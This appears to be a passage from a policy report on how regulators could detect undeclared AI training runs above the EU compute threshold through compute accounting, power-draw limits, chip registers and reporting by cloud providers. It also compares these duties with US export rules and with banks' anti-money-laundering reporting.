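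Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning of language models among their ordinary training runs, but they did test training mixed with inference as a disguise. A classifier trained only on ordinary work recognised 52% to 60% of this mixed work. After training on other disguises, the classifier recognised 87% to 100%. Classifiers can probably learn to recognise reinforcement learning too, but somebody first has to collect examples of it.

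Until then, a provider should treat the two groups of chips as one job if they regularly exchange data. The generating chips need updated copies of the model, so the traffic between the groups should be visible. The provider can also count chip-hours, which don't depend on what the chips are doing.

### Accounting for a whole cluster

A cloud provider can try to show that a cluster has no spare capacity for an undeclared run, instead of looking for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the entries, and together they see whether enough chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

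Suppose a cluster has 10,000 H100s. Over 90 days, it has 21.6 million chip-hours.

| Use | Chip-hours | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 9.0 million | Job logs and an audit |
| Inference for one large customer | 6.5 million | Network records and samples of the work |
| Many small customers | 3.0 million | Identity checks, and network records showing that their machines didn't work together |
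| Idle or under repair | 1.9 million | Power readings and repair logs |
| Unverified | 1.2 million | None |

Even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, 1.2 million chip-hours provide only about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU threshold of 10^25, so this cluster can't have hosted a complete undeclared run above the threshold during those 90 days. If the verifier couldn't confirm the inference, the unverified remainder would be 7.7 million chip-hours. At an ordinary 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a run above the threshold.

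Larger clusters need much more precise accounting. The 1.4 million chip-hours that could reach 10^25 operations at full 8-bit speed are 6.5% of this cluster's capacity, but only 0.65% of a 100,000-chip cluster's. Unaccounted-for chip-hours also add up over time and across sites, so a regulator has to consider them together.

A search for undeclared runs should include small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Even a single site with 5,000 H100s would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 59 days at 40% utilisation.

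Locking some chips into small groups would keep them out of large training runs and leave less to check. But those chips could still generate private training data, and the compute used to generate it counts towards the EU threshold.

Electricity readings are a poor substitute for checking each use. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can change. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. In simplified form:

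hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cluster's declared work totals 5 × 10^25 operations, each of which could have used between 1.0 and 1.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The total energy for that work is uncertain by 10^13 joules. If a hidden operation needs at least 0.8 picojoules, that energy could power up to 1.25 × 10^25 of them, even with no uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which sets a separate limit.

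In the worst case measured on A100 chips, an operator could hide work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. In a less extreme test, the operator could still hide at least 41%. This fell to 5.9% when the verifier could rerun the declared work under known conditions and the other limits were at their strictest.

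If those percentages also held for the 10,000 H100s in the example, which can perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision over 90 days, an operator could hide 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 41% but only 4.5 × 10^24 at 5.9%. The strictest checks would therefore rule out a hidden run above the EU threshold, but only on clusters of up to about 22,000 chips.

### Checks that don't need the cloud provider

A regulator may have to look for undeclared runs without the cloud provider's help, because the provider refuses or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. The regulator then has three main sources of evidence: a register of large clusters, the performance of released models, and people who know about the run.

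A register lists who has enough chips to train a large model, and where. As Ansari explains, the 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That requirement ended with the order. Reaching that speed with 16-bit numbers takes about 100,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three days. A register for that threshold would have to start at clusters about thirty times smaller.

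*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends compiling such a register by tracking chips from the factory, because few companies make them and hidden data centres are hard to spot. Inspectors could start counting chips now. Satellite or infrared images might reveal a large unregistered building, but they add little for rented chips, which are mostly in known commercial data centres. A register also can't show who rented the chips or why, so the regulator would mainly use it to identify which cloud providers to ask.

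Performance is an even less precise guide to training compute. Improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's scores as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so an honest developer might match models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP using as little as 2.5 × 10^24. A distilled model can also score higher than its training compute would suggest, because its total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. High scores are a fair reason to ask a developer for its records, but they are not evidence of a violation. They don't help detect a model that the developer keeps for internal use.

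Whistleblowers can supply the name of the model, the dates and the reason nobody declared the run, all of which the other two sources lack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Staff interviews have a similar weakness because they depend on how well people lie.

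Renting somewhat improves the odds of finding an undeclared run, because staff at the cloud provider may notice it as well as staff at the developer. A cloud engineer may know that one customer has kept 5,000 chips busy for two months but not why, while a researcher at the developer knows about the model but perhaps not the total computation. A reporting channel should therefore accept incomplete reports from staff at both companies, without requiring proof that a run crossed 10^25 FLOP. With a customer's name and rough dates, the regulator can request the bills and logs.

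## Whether cloud providers should report to governments themselves

A cloud provider may know for months that one customer has enough chips to train a very large model, and in most places no law requires it to tell anyone. Governments could get this information in several ways, which differ in who initiates contact, what the government receives and how early it receives it.

| Design | Who acts first | What the government receives | When | Use against undeclared runs |
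|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | The regulator, by asking | Bills and usage logs of a named customer | On request, perhaps years later | Only once the regulator has a name |
| Confirming a figure | The developer | A signed statement of chips and hours | With the developer's declaration | None |
| Know-your-customer checks | The provider, before renting out chips | Nothing, unless the law adds a duty to report | Before the work starts | Shows who is behind an account, but not how much it used |
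| Alerts | The provider, when a customer passes a set amount | The customer's identity and chip-hours so far | During the run | Good, if the customer uses one provider |
| Regular reports | The provider, on fixed dates | Totals for every large customer | Monthly to half-yearly | Good, even if the customer uses several |

Suppose a developer rents 3,250 H100s from one cloud provider on 1 March. The developer trains a model on them at 40% utilisation, reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 29 May and tells nobody.

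If the law only requires the provider to keep records, the regulator learns nothing that spring, but the logs will still exist if a whistleblower names the developer two years later. The provider never confirms anything, because the developer has to request confirmation. A know-your-customer check would have put some useful facts in the provider's files before 1 March. In Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's proposal, as Ansari summarises it, the provider finds out who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for.

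An alert would arrive while the model was still training. If the provider had to report any customer that passed 2.3 million chip-hours, the fewest that could plausibly reach 10^25 FLOP, it would send the alert on 30 March, when the run was about a third of the way to that threshold. A quarterly report would reach the regulator in April and a half-yearly one in July, after training had finished.

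Suppose the developer rents about 810 chips from each of four providers. No provider ever records more than 1.8 million chip-hours, so none sends an alert. Regular reports could still reveal the run if they had a lower threshold, for example 500,000 chip-hours a quarter. Each provider would report about 600,000 for March, and a regulator that added them up would get 2.4 million. This works only if the regulator can see that the four accounts belong to the same company, so regular reports depend on know-your-customer checks.

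### The American attempt

The United States came closest to a general system of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers and from companies with very large computing clusters. According to Heim and colleagues, the order also called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models.

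The Commerce Department proposed reporting rules for cloud providers on 29 January 2024. According to Crowell & Moring (2024), a law firm, the rules also carried out a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers. That order explains much of their design. American cloud providers would have had to write and run a customer identification programme, which the National Law Review compares to the checks banks make. They and their foreign resellers would also have had to report known cases of foreign persons training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

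The training reports concerned a handful of customers at most, while the identity checks covered ordinary cloud computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the rules applied to any service on which customers could run software of their choice, including storage and networking. The definition of a large AI model was also broad, and Commerce was to publish the technical limits later, so a provider reading the proposal could not tell how much computation would trigger a report.

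The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, objected in April that the definition of a covered service lacked "a coherent and rational scope". It also said the proposal didn't give providers adequate standards for a "risk-based" identification programme, and urged Commerce to gather more evidence before imposing requirements. These are fair criticisms of the draft, but they apply mostly to the identity checks. A duty limited to customers with more than 1,000 AI chips on a fast network would have a much clearer scope.

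The civil-liberties objection also concerns the breadth of the checks. A provider can't know which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule about foreigners also ends anonymous hosting for Americans. That would matter to a dissident or a journalist who rents a small server under a false name. Neither needs thousands of H100s, so checking only customers who rent above a high compute minimum would exempt both.

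President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the Department of Commerce had adopted the rules. Two months later, AGORA, an archive of AI laws, still listed Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as a proposal. The revocation did not by itself remove the legal basis for the identity checks, which also rested on the 2021 order, but the training reports came from the revoked order.

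Ansari considers the 2023 order an important precedent because it showed that reporting by cloud providers is workable, although nobody tested its accuracy against customers who cheat. This overstates the precedent for reports on customers, which never became compulsory. The order shows that a government could draft such a duty, but it is little evidence of how well providers would have carried it out.

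California's legislature passed a similar measure, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required operators of large clusters to check customers that rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to keep records for the state's attorney general. Unlike the federal proposal, it applied to domestic customers too. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, places its duties on developers.

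### What is in force at the end of 2026

American policy has since shifted its focus from AI safety to keeping advanced chips from China. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips but not from renting them abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency, that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

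A new rule has narrowed the gap since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers and who owns them, including indirectly. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

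Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and work as a whole. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has if it later starts to serve such customers. Data centres that were serving them before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

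760 H100s would take more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, or about four months at 60% with 8-bit numbers. The limit is therefore low enough to cover most clusters that could train a model above the EU threshold. But it measures computing speed, not accumulated use, so a provider can comply without adding up the operations that went into a model.

The rule also requires reporting, but for a different purpose. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are going to a company with American headquarters. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the exempt companies must file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster writes that whoever exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting. Either way, the reports are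 a condition for moving chips without a licence.

An earlier rule took a similar approach to chips sold to China itself. One of its licensing conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, requires the company receiving the chips to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

Two bills are pending:

- The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce apply export controls to remote use. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it could do so where use of the item might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the result as a licence requirement for foreign entities that want remote access to controlled items.
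- The Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in the House of Representatives on 26 June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce. Reporting would be voluntary, according to IANS (2026), in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Caixin Global, 2026). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but never got a vote in the Senate. The new one was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, the main criticism is that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

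When the Senate bill appeared in December 2025, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote use. BIS has now issued a rule without waiting for the Act, by attaching the conditions to the movement and use of the chips, which it already regulated, instead of to the cloud service. The rule probably doesn't cover every case the Act would, such as a Chinese company renting chips in an American data centre, where nothing has been exported.

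None of these measures would show a regulator how much computation an American or European developer had used, because they distinguish customers by nationality. A provider would not have to report a developer in San Francisco, however many chips the developer rented.

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models places no duties on cloud providers. Heim and colleagues point out that other European laws already do, covering personal data, child abuse material and terrorist content, so there is precedent for regulating them. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Ansari found in April 2026 that the UK, the EU and the US all lacked an independent technical means of verifying reported training compute. Singapore may regulate through data centres instead. Compute Forecast's opinion piece *Singapore's AI Data Center Standard* presents the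 country's licensing of AI data centres as a template for "compute permits".

### Why the duty might fall on cloud providers

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should be intermediaries between developers and the state. Providers would keep records, verify who their customers are and what they do, protect models against theft and, in some cases, deny chips to customers who break the rules. Reporting to a government is a separate function that builds on record-keeping and verification. Heim and colleagues intend these duties to complement those of developers, and would extend the American checks to domestic customers.

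One argument for having cloud providers report to governments is that few companies can build data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips. Regulating those companies would be easier than finding every developer, and would affect only their largest customers. The number of companies covered depends on the threshold. At 60% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 11,000 H100s, which limits the list to large providers. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes about 1,100, and many specialist firms have that many.

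The records also already exist, so reporting chip-hours by customer would need little new measurement. Finding out which accounts belong to the same company is harder, but the November rule already requires data centres to look into who owns their customers. A provider that has built a system to check for Chinese ownership could use much of it for any large customer.

For a compute threshold, the most important reason to have cloud providers report to governments themselves is that they are independent of the developer. Heim and colleagues warn that developers have growing incentives to obscure what they report about themselves. A provider that only rents out chips gains nothing if a customer's model falls just below 10^25 FLOP.

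Heim and colleagues also cite precedents. Airlines must verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse some passengers. Some countries require telecommunications companies to retain customer data. Banks are the closest parallel, because international standards require them to keep records, identify customers and act against illegal flows of money. Cloud providers could learn from the banks' experience, which has been mixed.

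### What banks' reports cost and yield

American banks send the government two main kinds of report. One is automatic and covers cash transactions above $10,000. The other requires judgement and covers activity the bank finds suspicious, generally involving $5,000 or more.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they spent about $2.4 billion on these duties and on sanctions checks, and employed 14,000 people to carry them out. They reviewed around 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of those reports. If that share held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

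The institute has an interest in making the system look wasteful, and follow-ups are only one measure of a report's value. Investigators also search old reports when they already have a suspect. The US Government Accountability Office (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, found that about 72% of staff surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. It also examined the costs at 11 banks, which came to about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

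Most of the banks' expense comes from judging suspicion across millions of customers. A cloud provider that had to report every customer above a fixed number of chip-hours would have far fewer cases and nothing to judge, so the cash reports are a better model. If ten providers each had 40 customers above the limit, they would send 400 reports a quarter, or about six per working day, which a small team could read.

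The Cloud Security Act follows the other model, in which a provider reports what it suspects. Reporting would be voluntary, so providers wouldn't have to build reporting systems like the banks'. But a provider that can choose when to report will mostly report customers it is willing to lose.

American banking law also makes it a crime to split a cash deposit into amounts below $10,000 to avoid a report, even if the money was earned legally. A compute law could similarly forbid dividing a training run among providers to stay below a reporting limit. The regulator would have to prove the motive, since developers also use several providers for price or availability, but developers would take a risk by discussing the plan in internal messages.

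### What customers would give away

A developer may accept that its cloud provider knows how many chips it rents and still object to a government having the same information. A sudden rise in chip-hours can reveal that a new model is coming. If the figures leaked, competitors and investors would learn from them. Foreign customers have an additional worry, because an American provider would report to the American government. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to public bodies.

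They reply that the data should be kept narrow. Chip-hours and machine types reveal nothing about code or training data. A report also adds little to what a developer above the threshold must already disclose, since the EU's documentation form asks for training time and the number of operations.

The reply is less convincing for everyone else. In the earlier example of a provider with 1,000 AI customers, 40 used enough chips to be reported, but only five were training a model above the threshold. The other 35 would have their business reported to a regulator even though the threshold law placed no duties on them. They might include a bank or a drug company with no interest in frontier AI. A government could reduce the harm by asking for ranges instead of exact figures, deleting reports on irrelevant customers, and forbidding the use of reports for tax, immigration or trade policy. Confirmation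 at the developer's request avoids the problem, because the developer decides what the provider may disclose.

### Cost and false alarms

Cost was a main complaint about the 2024 proposal, and Caixin Global reports that the technology industry expects the Remote Access Security Act to raise costs through stricter identity checks and monitoring. The expense depends heavily on the design. Keeping bills for ten years is cheap, but tracing the owners of every customer is expensive and, if banking is a guide, a greater burden on small providers. A law could exempt any provider that has no cluster big enough for a large training run, regardless of how many staff it has.

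The number of false alarms depends on what triggers a report. If providers had to report suspected training, they would rely on workload classification, and most flags could be wrong. If they reported chip-hours instead, they would be accusing no one, only stating that a customer had used a certain amount, which the bill can prove.

The drawback is that 2.3 million chip-hours cost only $5.75 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, and many companies that only run finished models spend more than that. Each new generation of chips also gives more operations per dollar. A limit in chip-hours allows more computation on faster chips, so a law should state the limit in operations at peak speed and require regular reviews. For a provider serving a well-known chatbot, one explanation a year should be enough, with a new alert only if the pattern of use changes.

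The government also needs staff to act on the alerts. Avellar and Grunewald report that BIS struggles to enforce its existing checks, and that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not be enough to fix this. They therefore favour having companies and accredited auditors do most of the work. The AI Office's unit of 36 people would also struggle if every large provider in the world began sending it reports.

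### Providers that compete with their customers

Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, own stakes in it and develop rival models. If they had to report on Anthropic to governments, they might use what they learned to compete with it, or they might protect it because they have invested in it.

The risk that a provider will misuse customer information depends on whether reporting gives it any new information. A report of chip-hours uses information the provider already has. But if customers had to state on a know-your-customer form what the chips are for, Google could learn when Anthropic plans to train its next model. The customer could avoid this by sending that answer directly to the regulator and giving the provider only a receipt.

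Investment is harder to deal with, because a provider with billions invested in a developer might be slow to send an alert that delays the developer's model. If the developer and provider belong to the same corporate group, the report is just another self-declaration. Heim and colleagues insist that internal use must count like a rental, so that a company can't escape reporting by failing to list itself as a customer. This closes a gap in coverage but doesn't make the report independent. For such companies, an outside auditor has to test the provider's records as well as the developer's. Avellar and Grunewald suggest similar audits for know-your-customer checks, though they expect only medium effectiveness from them.

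New duties could also strengthen the big providers by burdening their smaller rivals. Competition authorities in the US and UK were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers in 2024. Heim and colleagues expected their proposals from that year to have little effect on competition, since they concern only customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more. That assumption fails at the EU threshold, because a run on rented H100s can cost less than $20 million.

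### Moving the work elsewhere

A developer could avoid the reports by buying its own chips, but this would be too expensive to be worthwhile for a single model. Renting the 7 million chip-hours in the first example cost about $17.5 million at $2.50 each, while buying 3,250 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $97.5 million, excluding the building and electricity. The largest developers, however, train all the time and are already building their own data centres, so a law limited to rented chips would gradually cover less of the frontier. Governments would also need a register of large clusters.

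Providers can also rearrange their computing. On the day the November rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several data centres to consider whether to separate the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. Separating it is lawful and may even be what BIS wants, but the advice shows how quickly companies will adjust to a limit that applies to linked sites.

Renting hardware abroad is cheaper than buying it. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it, because AI work would otherwise move to places with less oversight. This matters less for the EU than it seems, because a developer that trains in a country without reporting still has to comply with the AI Act if it sells the model in Europe. The regulator would, however, lose the cloud provider's evidence about the training.

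### Whose law applies

Suppose an American developer rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from a company based in Singapore and sells the finished model in Europe. Malaysia could regulate the data center, Singapore the cloud provider, the United States the chips and the developer, and the EU the sale of the model. At present none of them would receive a report on how much computation the developer used.

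The United States has the longest reach because its export law applies to American chips wherever they are, and the November rule applies to data centres in any country. Foreign providers have a strong reason to comply, because they want to buy more chips. BIS already uses this incentive to obtain regular reports. According to Avellar and Grunewald, foreign data centres that it has approved in advance must keep inventories of their chips and report every six months. BIS could also make reporting on large customers' training runs a condition of approval, although other governments would probably object to having their companies' AI projects reported to Washington.

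The EU has no comparable control over the chips, which is why Erben and colleagues suggest voluntary confirmation. Their figure of 75% of data centres outside Europe may exaggerate the problem, though, because the largest American cloud providers also have subsidiaries, customers and data centres in the EU. The EU could order those companies to report on a customer in Texas and fine them if they refused. But the order might conflict with their contracts or with American law, and a provider with no European business could ignore it. Agreements between governments would be slower but more reliable. Each government would collect reports from providers on its own territory and pass on those about models sold elsewhere.

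### Voluntary confirmation or a legal duty

Voluntary confirmation needs no new law or agreement with Washington. Confidentiality is not an obstacle because the customer consents, and the provider only has to sign a summary of its own bills. A developer that declares 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP has a good reason to ask for confirmation, because it makes an audit less likely.

If providers give statements only when developers ask for them, the developers with the most to hide won't ask, and a provider can refuse those that do. A developer may even choose a provider that never gives statements and then claim that the refusal was outside its control.

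For declared models, the EU could fix most of this by changing two duties. The developer of any model within a factor of three of the threshold would have to submit a statement from every cloud provider it used. If one was missing, the law would presume that the model was above the threshold until the developer showed otherwise. Cloud providers that do business in the EU would have to supply these statements when their customers asked for them. This would be a small burden, and the EU's Data Act already obliges them to help customers switch to a competitor. Both duties apply to companies that sell something in Europe, so the location of the chips matters much less. The changes would require legislation, because the Commission's guidelines can't bind cloud providers.

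Undeclared runs will be missed if cloud providers only confirm what developers declare. To find them, someone other than the developer must be required to report without being asked. The least intrusive option is to have providers send alerts, with know-your-customer checks to show who is behind each account. Regular reports on all large customers would catch more, especially runs split among several providers, but they would also give governments an ongoing record of how much computing power every major company uses. It would be sensible to start with alerts and move to regular reports only if developers are found to be splitting runs this way.

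The alerts would have to begin in the United States to be of much use, since so many of the providers, chips and developers are American. The Bureau of Industry and Security has shown that it can make data centres investigate their customers. Its November rule, which is open for comment until 19 January 2027, concerns companies from China and other embargoed countries. Extending the checks to American developers would require a different legal basis and a government that wanted to use it.
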